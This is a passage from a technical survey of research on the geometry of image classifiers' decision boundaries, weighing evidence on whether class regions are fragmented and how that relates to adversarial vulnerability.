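In *Persistent Classification*, Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) measure how firmly an image sits within its class by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. An image is (γ, σ)-stable if at least a share γ of the noisy copies keep its label. Its γ-persistence is the largest σ up to which it remains stable. To estimate it, they start with one σ that is too small and one too large, then repeatedly halve the interval between them. They usually set γ to 0.7, because values close to 1 require many more samples.

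For a flat boundary at distance m, the share of noisy copies that keep the label is Φ(m/σ), so the 0.7-persistence is 1.91m, which is proportional to the margin. Real boundaries can behave very differently. For an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 200 units, natural images had an average 0.7-persistence of 0.73, which corresponds to noise about 20 units long. The average attack on the same network was 2.4 units long. A flat boundary at that distance would give a persistence of 4.6, so the measured value mostly reflects which labels occupy the space much farther from the image.

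Adversarial images tend to have low persistence. For goldfinch photographs and the ImageNet network VGG16, it averaged 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. An attack that stops just past a flat boundary would also produce a low value, so this difference alone is weak evidence about the boundary's shape. Bell and colleagues also measured persistence along the straight line from a goldfinch image to an adversarial one. Across a flat boundary, it would fall to zero and then rise symmetrically. In their example, it dropped sharply around the crossing, and they infer that the boundary curves in favour of the original class.

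### Searching for the boundary in many directions

An ordinary attack finds one short path to the boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, look for many. Their search minimizes

1 / L(x + δ) + κ‖δ‖

where L is the loss for the correct label, ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation and κ sets how strongly the search favours short ones. The perturbed image must have a wrong label and valid pixel values. After finding the first perturbation, the search looks for the next shortest one at right angles to it, then for one at right angles to both, and so on. Some earlier studies instead clipped invalid pixel values afterwards, which tilts the directions. In a check on 100 MNIST images, Paiton and colleagues found that clipping left no pair exactly perpendicular.

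They applied the search to 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, and found 50 directions for each. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The counts below are their reported accuracies divided by each network's clean accuracy.

| ℓ2 distance | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
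|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

*Number of images, out of 100, with the boundary within the stated distance.*

For the ordinary network, even the tenth direction reaches the boundary within a distance of 0.25 for 89 images. If the search finds the shortest paths accurately, the boundary must bend around the image or have many facets. With a single flat boundary, every direction at right angles to the shortest path would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. Nine flat boundaries, one per rival class, could account for at most nine independent directions.

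The boundary could still have large gaps between these directions. To check, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space spanned by the perturbations they had found, and located the boundary along each by binary search. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and ever more slowly as they added dimensions. They take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

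The averages probably make the boundary look closer than it is, because they exclude crossings outside the valid pixel range, which tend to be farther away. After this exclusion, at least 40% of the sampled directions remained for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the robust one. On MNIST, where many pixels are at an extreme value, about 90% of the crossings fell outside the range once the ordinary network's search space had six dimensions. The search can also miss the nearest point, which makes the boundary look farther away than it is.

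A pair of larger networks, WideResNet-70-16, gave similar results. The two ordinary networks differed little, and the larger robust network had somewhat longer distances than the smaller one. Adversarial training made a much bigger difference than the choice of network, although both designs belong to the same family. Fifty directions are only 1.6% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and finding a wrong label in all of them doesn't show whether the wrongly labelled points form one component or fifty.

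### How sharply the boundary bends

At a point on the boundary between the correct class i and a rival j, the difference between their scores, F = f_i − f_j, is zero. Along a direction v of length 1 within the surface, the curvature is

κ(v) = −vᵀHv / ‖∇F‖

where ∇F is the gradient of F and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. If the boundary were a sphere of radius r around the image, the curvature would be 1/r in every direction. A positive value therefore means that the boundary curls around the image, and a negative value means that it bends away. The principal curvatures are the values along the perpendicular directions that best describe the bending, and a CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 of them at each point.

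Without dividing by the gradient's length, multiplying all the scores by 10 would multiply the measured curvature by 10, even though the boundary would not move. Paiton and colleagues list a formula from 2018 that leaves out this step. Their own method needs a network with smooth second derivatives. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere. They therefore trained networks with a smooth activation function, which hardly affected accuracy.

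They measured curvature in ten directions for each of 50 images. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary curved both ways, depending on the direction. In ordinary networks, the curvature near the images tended to be negative. Adversarial training flattened the boundary, especially close to the images, and the difference was larger in the directions the attack had found than in random ones. Flatter boundaries accompanied larger margins, but adversarial training changes both at once, so the comparison cannot show that one causes the other.

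### Which labels lie near an image

The search also records the wrong label found in each direction. Paiton and colleagues summarize these labels by their entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of each label. Entropy is zero if every direction leads to the same class and highest if all nine wrong classes are equally common.

| Class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, adversarially trained |
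|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |

If the logarithm is natural, the maximum is 2.20, and the rise for cats on ResNet-50 is equivalent to going from 4.8 equally common labels to 7.2. Entropy rose in eight of the ten classes on ResNet-50 and in six on WideResNet, the larger network. On WideResNet, however, entropy fell for cats, and the fall for ships seen on ResNet-50 almost disappeared. With only ten images per class, these changes are too uncertain to explain why one class is weaker than another.

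Entropy measures how varied a class's neighbours are. This is relevant to the fragmentation explanation, in which a group with many differently labelled neighbours has more chances of a badly placed boundary. Entropy doesn't measure how many regions a class is split into, since a class with a single region can border all nine others.

### Estimating boundary area from adversarial error

For a small budget ε, the share of data within ε of the boundary is about 2ε times the density-weighted area, by the slab argument. To estimate this area, one can attack every test image, including those the network already mislabels, and record the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the network's label. The share of images with a recorded length below ε, plotted against ε, starts at zero, and half its initial slope is the estimated area.

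Published curves of adversarial error give a rougher estimate of the boundary's area. Each curve starts at the clean error rate and rises only when perturbations cause errors on images that the network first labeled correctly. The area is half the curve's initial slope if the network labels all data near the boundary correctly, and equals the slope if it mislabels half of that data.

For Paiton and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50, adversarial error rises from 4.75% with no perturbation to 48.57% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, a slope of about 4.4. For the adversarially trained network, it rises from 9.17% to 13.71%, a slope of about 0.45. The ordinary network therefore seems to have roughly ten times as much weighted boundary area, if both networks mislabel a similar share of the data near their boundaries. But these slopes come from 46 and 5 images, so given sampling error, the true ratio could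 be anywhere from about four to more than twenty.

A budget of 0.1 is also large for the ordinary network, since it reaches almost half the images, and the average slope up to that point may differ from the initial slope. In the earlier example with ten tight groups on a line, the initial slope is zero, yet every point can be at risk just above a budget of 0.05. Smaller budgets avoid this problem but require more images. At a slope of 0.45, a budget of 0.02 reaches about 90 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which gives a random error of about 10%. For a single class, it reaches about nine images, and the error is about a third.

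The ℓ2 norm suits this estimate best because the thickness of an ℓ∞ slab depends on the boundary's direction. An attack that misses the nearest boundary makes the slope too low. Curvature can also distort comparisons between classes because it makes the slab thicker on one side of the boundary and thinner on the other. To keep this error below 10% at a budget of 0.01, the average of the 3,071 principal curvatures must be less than about 0.0065 in absolute value.

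### Counting the clusters in a class

Counting clusters requires only the images or their features, without any boundary. A mixture model treats the images of a class as draws from several Gaussian clouds and estimates the centre, spread and share of each. More clouds always fit at least as well, so researchers add a penalty. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), for example, is

BIC = p ln N − 2 ln L

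where p is the number of estimated parameters, N is the number of images and L is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The count with the lowest BIC wins.

This count depends strongly on the number of features and the assumed shape of the clouds. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. If each image has 512 features and each cloud can stretch in any direction, an extra cloud adds 131,841 parameters and about 1.1 million to the penalty. If the features are reduced to ten, it adds 66 parameters and about 560 to the penalty. The same class may appear to have one cluster with 512 features and several with ten. A mixture model can also fit several Gaussians to one curved group of images, so the best count may exceed the number of separate groups.

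Density-based clustering makes no assumption about the shape of clusters. In DBSCAN, a common version, a core point is one with at least a minimum number of neighbours within a radius r. Core points within r of each other join the same cluster, and points more than r from every core point count as noise. Suppose points 0.1 apart fill three stretches of a line, from 0 to 1, from 1.5 to 2.5 and from 6 to 7. With a minimum count of three, a radius of 0.2 gives three clusters, 0.6 gives two and 4 gives one.

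In high dimensions, the useful range of radii can be very narrow. For standard Gaussian noise in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all pairs of points are between 75 and 82 apart. Raising the radius by 9%, from 75 to 82, can therefore take the points from having almost no neighbours to almost all being in one cluster.

Silhouette scores rate a clustering that another method has produced. For each point, a is the mean distance to the rest of its cluster and b is the mean distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is

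s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and ranges from −1 to 1. Evenly spread points between 0 and 1 have no clusters, yet cutting them in half gives an average score of 0.63. The simulated clusters of Li, Pan and colleagues, which hardly ever overlap, score only about 0.29, because noise in thousands of directions makes a almost as large as b. The score also requires at least two clusters, so it can never show that a class has just one.

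The number of clusters can also depend on the layer. *Topology Applied to Machine Learning* describes experiments by Naitzat and colleagues in which a dataset's topology became simpler from layer to layer. A class may therefore have several clusters in an early layer and fewer in the last. A convincing count would come with the layer specified, hold over a range of settings, and differ from the count the same procedure gives for random data with the same overall spread.

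Reducing the dimension can also remove a real gap between groups. Suppose two groups are centred on −1 and 1 in one feature, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a second feature has a standard deviation of 5 in both groups. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variance, would keep the second feature and show a single cloud. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation first would make the groups easier to find.

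### Why a t-SNE or UMAP picture is not evidence of separation

Papers often show a class's features as coloured clusters in two-dimensional plots. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that they are neighbours, then places the points in two dimensions so that the probabilities stay similar. It adjusts the distance scale for each point so that all points have about the same effective number of neighbours. Dense and sparse groups can therefore look equally large, and the gaps between clusters do not correspond to distances in feature space. UMAP starts from a graph of nearest neighbours and also adjusts distances locally. Depending on their settings, both methods can split a continuous group of points into separate clusters or place separate groups side by side.

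In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) provide a case where the true shape of the class regions is known. They used the image network data2vec, first with its original weights and a new linear output layer, and then after further training on ImageNet labels. In both cases, each class has a convex region in the last layer. The t-SNE plot showed this quite clearly after the further training, but much less clearly before it.

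These maps also don't show how the classifier labels the space between the images. A gap on the map might contain another label, the same label or no possible image. Paiton and colleagues instead draw flat cross-sections of input space, which preserve distances and show the label at every point. Each cross-section covers only one plane, so two patches that look separate on it may join outside that plane.

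### Convexity scores

Tětková and colleagues also measure how close a class's region is to being convex in each layer. For the Euclidean score, they choose pairs of images with the same predicted label, take ten equally spaced points on the line between their features, and run the rest of the network on each point. The score is the share of points that get the same label as the pair. This tests the decision region directly, but a low score doesn't mean the region is disconnected, since a curved path within it might still join the two images.

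The graph score uses only features of real images. Each image is linked to its ten nearest neighbours, and an algorithm finds the shortest path through these links between two images of the same class. The path's score is the fraction of images between them that have that class's label, so three out of four scores 0.75. A direct link scores 1, and a pair with no connecting path scores 0. With random labels, the average score is about 1 divided by the number of classes.

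The two scores can disagree. In the last layer, the Euclidean score is always 1, but the graph score was lower, sometimes considerably, because a convex region can contain separate groups of images. A low graph score can also result from too few images or links. Neither score measures robustness. Tětková and colleagues found that classes with higher scores before further training were recognized somewhat better afterward, with correlations of 0.22 for the graph score and 0.24 for the Euclidean score.

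### Persistent homology of the boundary

Persistent homology uses sample points to estimate how many components and holes a shape has. It links points that lie within a chosen distance, counts the components and holes, and repeats the count as the distance grows. Features that last over a wide range of distances probably belong to the shape, while brief ones are probably noise.

*Topological Data Analysis of Decision Boundaries with Application to Model Selection* (Ramamurthy, Varshney and Mody, 2018) adapts this to the boundary between two classes. The method first links nearby points with different labels, because the boundary must pass between them. It then links points of the same class that share a neighbour from the other class, and fills in the triangles and higher-dimensional shapes that the links form. When the boundary is smooth, the two classes together have one more component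 than the boundary does. For example, if class A consists of two separate discs surrounded by class B, there are two boundary circles and three regions.

The count depends on scale here too. In one test, the true boundary consisted of two circles of different sizes, with points packed more densely around the smaller one. No single linking distance recovered both circles. Ramamurthy and colleagues then adjusted the linking distance according to how far each point was from its nearest neighbours in the other class. This gave the correct count when they multiplied the local distance by a factor between about 1 and 1.2. With larger multipliers, the holes closed one after the other and only the two components remained.

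Their theorem guarantees the right answer when the sample covers the whole boundary closely enough. The largest permitted gap is about 0.17 times a length that shrinks where the boundary bends sharply or two of its sheets come close together. Sampling this densely is infeasible in high dimensions, since even a grid with two points per axis on a 3,071-dimensional surface would have about 10⁹²⁴ points. The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) notes that the method may need very large samples and describes a later method that selects informative points.

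On real images, Ramamurthy and colleagues used about 1,000 test images per class. They computed the measure with the true labels to describe the data, and again with a network's predicted labels to describe the network. The two tables for holes are identical for all 45 pairs of MNIST digits. The networks were more than 99% accurate on average, so the two sets of labels were almost the same. The method also had no information about the space between the images. The results therefore describe the arrangement of the test images more than the network's boundary, and could be the same for a robust and a fragile network.

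Testing whether a decision region is connected requires checking how the classifier labels points between images. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) does this by constructing paths and loops through the space between images.

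## Whether trained classifiers have one region per class or many

The fragmentation explanation assumes that trained networks split a class into several components in input space. Nguyen and colleagues proved that certain narrow networks cannot do this. Ordinary image classifiers are too wide for the theorem to apply, so only experiments can show whether they split classes. Most experiments look for a path between two images along which the predicted class stays the same, which shows that the images lie in the same component. A failed search is inconclusive, because it may have missed a path that exists.

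### Building a path between two images

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, introduced a simple search. (Of this group, only Alhussein Fawzi also worked on the latent-space theorem.) Given two inputs with the same label, the search works as follows:

1. Take the point halfway between them.
2. If the network gives that point a different label, move it by the smallest perturbation that restores the original one.
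3. Draw straight lines from both inputs to the halfway point and check the label at sample points along them.
4. If any sample has the wrong label, repeat the procedure on each half of the path.

They ran the search on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, with 1,000 pairs of each of three kinds. The first kind was two photographs with the same label. The second paired a photograph with an adversarial image, a picture of something else that a perturbation had moved into the photograph's class. The third paired a photograph with random noise that a perturbation had moved into its class. The search found a path for all 3,000 pairs, and the paths were nearly straight.

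However, the regions are not convex. A random point on the straight line between two photographs from a class kept the label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more photographs from a class usually lost it.

The adversarial pairs are the most relevant to the fragmentation explanation. When a perturbation changes an image's label from "panda" to "gibbon", the altered image could lie in a small, isolated "gibbon" region or in the same region as real photographs of gibbons. In all 1,000 tests of this kind, the search connected the adversarial image to a real photograph with the same label.

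In *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition by requiring a loss below 0.001 along the whole path, which means the network gives the class a probability above 99.9% throughout. They took the point with the highest loss on the straight line between two images, lowered its loss by changing it only at right angles to the line, and connected both images to the new point. With GoogLeNet, one round of this was enough to connect two real images. Connecting a real image of a golf ball to an image of a revolver that the network labelled "golf ball" took several rounds and gave a more crooked path.

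Vrabel and colleagues also compared 5,000 straight lines between two real images with 5,000 between a real image and an adversarial one. The median of the lowest probability along each line was about 17% for the real pairs and 0.25% for the pairs with an adversarial image. These figures apply only to the straight lines, and the researchers completed the low-loss paths for only a few examples.

### The ship study and a smaller test on ten classes

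Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, checked the straight line between every pair of CIFAR-10 test ships that their network classified correctly. On 89% of the lines, the label stayed "ship" throughout. Every ship was connected directly in this way to at least 220 others, and every pair was connected by some path, often through other ships.

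This network was simpler than most image classifiers. It distinguished only ships from planes, so a line that left the "ship" region could enter only the "plane" region. Its input was 200 numbers that summarize an image (wavelet coefficients) instead of the 3,072 pixel values, and its test accuracy was 84.05%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary infer that the ship region is star-shaped, which means that some point in it can be connected to every other by a straight line that stays inside the region. Their counts do not establish this, because they report no ship with a direct line to every other ship.

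Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, tested a ResNet-50 on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, with 25 pairs of images. In input space, a straight line between the two images stayed in the class for 19 pairs, and a curved path did so for the other six. In an early layer's feature space, a straight line was enough for 14 pairs and 11 needed a curved path. In the last feature space, all 25 straight lines stayed in the class, which is guaranteed because each class's region is convex there. Gu and Borovykh note that their tests leave open whether a class also has disconnected parts.

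### Why long lines can stay in a class when short perturbations leave it

The label often stays the same along the straight line between two photographs, yet a far shorter adversarial perturbation changes it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offer an explanation. They measured the curvature of the decision boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in two small networks, LeNet and NiN, and found that the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few.

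The curved directions were largely the same from image to image. The researchers computed 200 shared directions from 100 training images and found that LeNet's boundary also curved strongly along the leading ones near other images. Noise confined to the 200 directions changed LeNet's labels much more often than equally large noise in the remaining 2,872. The researchers then measured how much of the length of different perturbations lay in the 200 directions.

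| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

*Length of the part in the 200 shared directions, divided by the whole length.*

The value for random noise matches the value expected by chance, √(200/3072) ≈ 0.255. Squaring the values shows that the 200 directions contain about 41% of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation for LeNet, but only 1% of the squared length of the difference between two images. Photographs therefore differ mostly in directions that hardly affect the label, while attacks use directions that do. A region can be long in the first kind of direction and thin in the second, so every image in it can be near a boundary even though all of them are in one connected component.

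The curvature also gives some evidence against tiny pockets next to the images. The boundary of a ball-shaped pocket would curve equally in every direction, but the measured boundaries are flat in most directions. A pocket with flat sides, such as one cube of a checkerboard, could still fit the measurements.

The average curvature had one sign near 94% to 97% of natural images and the opposite sign near 93% to 96% of slightly perturbed ones. (The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which sign goes with which.) Fawzi and colleagues used this difference to detect adversarial images in three ImageNet networks. On GoogLeNet, detection was more than 95% accurate, but less accurate when the perturbations were two or five times as long.

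### Filling a loop with a mesh

A region can be connected and still have a hole through it. In a ring-shaped region, for example, a path connects any two points, but a loop around the hole cannot shrink to a point without leaving the region. A connected region is called simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. Equivalently, every loop is the edge of a continuous surface, shaped like a stretched disc, that lies within the region.

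In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün look for such surfaces. They take four images with the same predicted label and connect them in a ring, using the 2017 path search for each side. They keep this loop fixed and fill it in four steps:

1. Cover the loop with one four-sided patch, whose points are weighted averages of the four images.
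2. Check the label on a grid of points across the patch.
3. If a point has the wrong label, split the patch into four. If a new interior corner has the wrong label, perturb it slightly to bring it back into the class.
4. Repeat the check and the split on every patch that fails, up to 14 levels deep.

A patch can skip the grid check if all four corners have the right label and lie within half a grey level of each other. This distance is the root-mean-square difference over all pixel values, and one grey level is 1/255 of the range. A loop counts as filled only if every patch passes either the grid check or this corner test. If some patches still fail after splitting reaches level 14, the loop counts as unresolved.

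They tried one loop for each of the 1,000 ImageNet labels on six networks and filled all 6,000.

| Network | Loops filled | Filled by the first patch | Mean number of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15.9% | 15,644 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 6.5% | 24,248 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 8.4% | 21,188 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 1,000 of 1,000 | 38.6% | 5,197 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 27.9% | 6,799 |
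| Swin-T | 1,000 of 1,000 | 41.5% | 4,462 |

No loop needed more than ten levels. The total includes 37 loops in which the researchers replaced one or two unusable images and 24 that they ran again because the output was missing. They used the first four images that each network assigned to a label, rather than a random sample.

They also compared trained and untrained networks on CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. An untrained network gives almost every image the same label, so they subtracted each class's average score to get a mixture of labels. They filled all 2,000 loops in two trained networks, but only 877 of 1,520 in two untrained ones. On average, 82% of the first patch already had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the untrained ones.

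Training therefore seems to produce regions that are easier to fill. But the score adjustment also changes the regions, so it may account for some of the difference. The 643 unresolved loops may have fillings that the method could not find within 14 levels.

### Testing the method on a known hole

Swaminathan and Akgün tested their method on an artificial region with a known hole, because a method that filled every loop could not show whether a region has a hole. The region is a ring in two of the 3,072 coordinates and unrestricted in the other 3,070. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, a loop around it remained unresolved, and 14,732 patches were stuck at the last level. A loop that did not go around the hole needed one patch. The method detected the hole at every tested radius down to 0.5 grey levels, but at 0.25 and below it filled the loop and missed the hole.

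Changing every pixel value by half a grey level moves a CIFAR image an ℓ2 distance of about 0.11 and an ImageNet image about 0.76. The CIFAR distance is about the size of the margins Paiton and colleagues found for an ordinary network, so the mesh can miss features that small. When the researchers rechecked two filled loops on a finer grid, six of 8,450 points had the wrong label, all in patches where the grid check had been skipped. When they lowered the threshold to an eighth of a grey level, they filled 118 of 121 loops and failed to repair a corner in the other three.

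Filling loops also cannot rule out islands of other classes inside a region. Removing a ball from three-dimensional space still leaves room for any loop to move around the gap and shrink to a point. In 3,072 dimensions, a hole has to extend through nearly all of them to stop a loop from shrinking. The "dog" region could therefore surround thousands of small "cat" islands and still be simply connected. The loops themselves are more relevant to the fragmentation explanation, because they show that the four images of each label were connected in all six ImageNet networks.

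### One perturbation for a hundred images

*Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It estimates that about 10^O(100) regions of high confidence surround each image, where O(100) means an exponent on the order of 100. The estimate comes from an attack that adds the same perturbation to many images and makes the classifier assign each one a label the attacker chose for it. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, one perturbation could do this to about 160 images at once.

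Suppose N cells, each a patch of high confidence in some class, surround every image, and C is the number of classes. A perturbation moves each image into one of its cells. If every class is equally likely, the chance of the right label is 1/C for one image and (1/C)ⁿ for n images. For a suitable perturbation to exist, there must be about Cⁿ cells to choose from. If n_max is the largest number of images that one perturbation can attack, then

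N ≈ C^n_max

With 1,000 classes and 100 images, this gives 10³⁰⁰ cells.

The estimate assumes that the cells around different images are arranged independently, and that the attacker succeeds only because there are so many of them. The same attack can work with far fewer cells. Suppose that each of 100 images has one cell per class around it, and that the directions to the 999 wrong classes are perpendicular to one another and to those of every other image. These 99,900 directions fit into the network's 150,528 input dimensions. The attacker adds up one step per image, each towards the cell of the label chosen for that image. Each step is perpendicular to the other images' directions, so it does not affect their labels. The sum is ten times as long as one step and changes all 100 labels, with 1,000 cells per image instead of the 10³⁰⁰ that the formula gives.

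Fort also did not test whether cells of the same class are connected. A cell is a patch of high confidence, and two cells can belong to one connected region if the classifier assigns the same label, at lower confidence, along a path between them. A standard attack would not reach many of the cells, because even at the highest resolution the perturbations were well above the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

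The experiments may still indicate how irregular the boundary is. A network trained on randomly assigned labels allowed more simultaneous attacks than one trained on real labels, while averaging several networks' scores allowed fewer. Random noise was about as easy to attack as real images, so the irregularity is not limited to the area around real images.

### Why a flat slice can show many islands

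Fort also searched for a two-dimensional slice of input space in which the labels form a picture. In one slice, the points classified as "laptop" make up the letters AGI against a background of "daisy". This slice therefore contains at least three separate pieces of "laptop".

Separate pieces in a slice can belong to one component, like the islands of an archipelago, which are separate at sea level and joined on the sea floor. For example, let class A contain every point (x, y, z) with

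z < cos x + cos y

The flat slice at z = 1 shows a separate island of A around every peak of the right-hand side. All the islands are connected through the region below z = −2, which belongs entirely to A. A flat slice of CIFAR-10's input space leaves out 3,070 dimensions, and regions that look separate in the slice could be connected through those.

*Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2024) counted such islands systematically, using a method from *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, 2022). The researchers placed a plane through three CIFAR-10 training images of the same class, checked the network's label at 2,500 points on the plane and counted the connected patches. They averaged the count over 500 planes per network. As they widened the networks, the average rose and fell with the test error. It was higher when they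 randomly reassigned the labels of 10% of the training images. Using the same method, they also found islands in the feature spaces of hidden layers, with fewer in later layers.

These counts measure how often labels change on planes near the data, so they do not contradict the path-finding results.

### Why regions tend to join in high dimensions

Vrabel and colleagues suspect that high dimension is enough to make a class's regions join up. Their argument uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly placed sites form large connected groups. They divide input space into small cubes and suppose each cube gets its label at random, independently of the others. In d dimensions, each cube has 2d neighbours, so the cubes with a given label form one huge connected group once they make up more than roughly 1/(2d) of all cubes. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, that is about 1 cube in 6,000.

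Vrabel and colleagues present this as a conjecture about untrained networks, because the labels of neighbouring inputs are not independent. They expect this dependence to make regions more connected. As a check, they found a low-loss path between two synthetic inputs in an untrained ResNet18.

Random labels also show that connectedness is a poor guide to robustness. Suppose a coin toss decides the class of each unit cube in the 100-dimensional checkerboard from the case for fragmentation. Each cube has 200 neighbours, about half of them in its own class, so nearly all the cubes of a class form a single component. For each coordinate, a point has about a 20% chance of being within 0.1 of a neighbouring cube, and half of those neighbours have the other label. The chance that no cube with the other label is within 0.1 is therefore at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. More than 99.99% of points are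 at risk, just as on the regular checkerboard, where every cube is a separate component.

### How one region can come close to every image

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found a similar arrangement in trained networks. They started from a source image, such as a goose, and moved towards a target image, such as a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the movement that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then added a small correction that raised it. The final image looked almost exactly like the terrier, but the network still classified it as "goose" with high confidence.

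Balasubramanian and colleagues tried this with five ImageNet images from different classes, using all 20 source-target pairs. It worked for nearly every pair, on both an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. The model's confidence usually also stayed high along the straight line from the source to the final image. The researchers therefore describe a class region as a star with a very large number of arms, perhaps one for every image of every other class.

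Some of the cells Fort counts as separate could be arms of this kind. A patch of "goose" next to a terrier would look isolated if one examined only the terrier's surroundings, even though a straight line within the "goose" region connects it to a real goose. The region could then have more boundary near images of many other classes while remaining a single component.

The adversarially trained network's regions also have arms, so having arms cannot explain why ordinary networks are less robust. Robustness depends on how close the arms come to the images. An image can look like a terrier to a person and still differ from the original by more than the attacker is allowed to change it.

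### What tests on sampled images can miss

In the 2017 study, all 1,000 searches for a path between two photographs succeeded. If the pairs were a random sample, then with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of all pairs are unconnected. If every class had the same share q of its images in a second component, two random images of a class would be in different components with probability 2q(1 − q), so q could be at most about 0.15%. But the test might have missed a larger split in a few classes, for example if about six of the 1,000 had half of their images in a second component. The study also checked each path only at sample points, so a path could cross a thin region with another label unnoticed.

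A test between two photographs cannot detect a component that contains no photographs. The adversarial and noise pairs in the 2017 study provide the most direct large-scale evidence about other inputs, but they come from a single early network. The attacks also targeted the class of a chosen photograph, whereas an image's margin depends on the nearest wrong label. A search that follows the gradient may also be more likely to end in a wide region than in a small one. Small extra components could therefore exist near the images, and these experiments do not show how many there are or how much boundary they add.

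Finally, some of these connections may exist only outside the valid range of pixel values. A straight line between two valid images stays within that range, but the points that a search perturbs may not. Swaminathan and Akgün, for example, allow values outside it.

### What remains of the fragmentation explanation

The evidence is against the literal fragmentation explanation, in which a class's images are spread over several disconnected regions. Researchers found connecting paths for every pair of images they searched, in networks trained without any defence, which have almost no robust accuracy under standard attacks. If nearly all the images of every class lie in one region, the number of regions cannot explain why one class or network is more vulnerable than another.

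A narrower possibility is that a class has small, separate regions that contain no photographs but lie close enough to them to add boundary within an attacker's reach. The path experiments don't rule this out. However, adversarial images are the most likely place to find such regions, and all 1,000 adversarial images in the 2017 study were connected to real photographs.

The more plausible version does not depend on the number of components. A single connected region can be so folded, or have so many parts of other classes' regions extending into it, that a large area of boundary lies near its images. The region would then look fragmented in flat slices and along straight lines. This version still links density-weighted boundary area to vulnerability, and it predicts that classes with more label changes close to their images are easier to attack.

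Mouton and colleagues provide some indirect support for measuring area instead of counting pieces. They used their slices to predict the gap between a network's training and test accuracy on a public benchmark. The number of islands scored an average of 17.0 on the benchmark's test tasks, while the share of the slice covered by other classes scored 25.9 (higher is better). A measure based on margins scored slightly higher, at 27.3. These scores don't measure accuracy under attack.

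The path experiments also support the merging explanation's premise that networks place a class's images in one region. But the results of Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks do the same. If so, joining the images cannot explain why ordinary networks are vulnerable, and the merging explanation depends on how the boundary follows the clusters inside that region, as in the feature-averaging model.

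## Whether classes with more varied images are easier to attack

The fragmentation and merging explanations both suggest that a class should be easier to attack when its images form several clusters, even if all the images lie in one connected region. This is either because more boundary runs between the clusters (fragmentation) or because one rule has to cover them all (merging). Finding that more varied classes are easier to attack would therefore not show which explanation is right, but finding no such link would count against both.

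Spread and clustering are different kinds of variety. A single broad cloud of images can have a larger spread than three tight clusters.

### How much robustness differs between classes

Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained networks on six datasets and measured robust accuracy for each class. The gap between the strongest and weakest class was 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (ten classes much like CIFAR-10's), and up to 80 points on ImageNet. They plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the gaps across all classes in those datasets may be wider.

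The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD for two training methods. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes changes in the network's output when an image is perturbed.

| Class | Standard adversarial training | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% |
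| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% |
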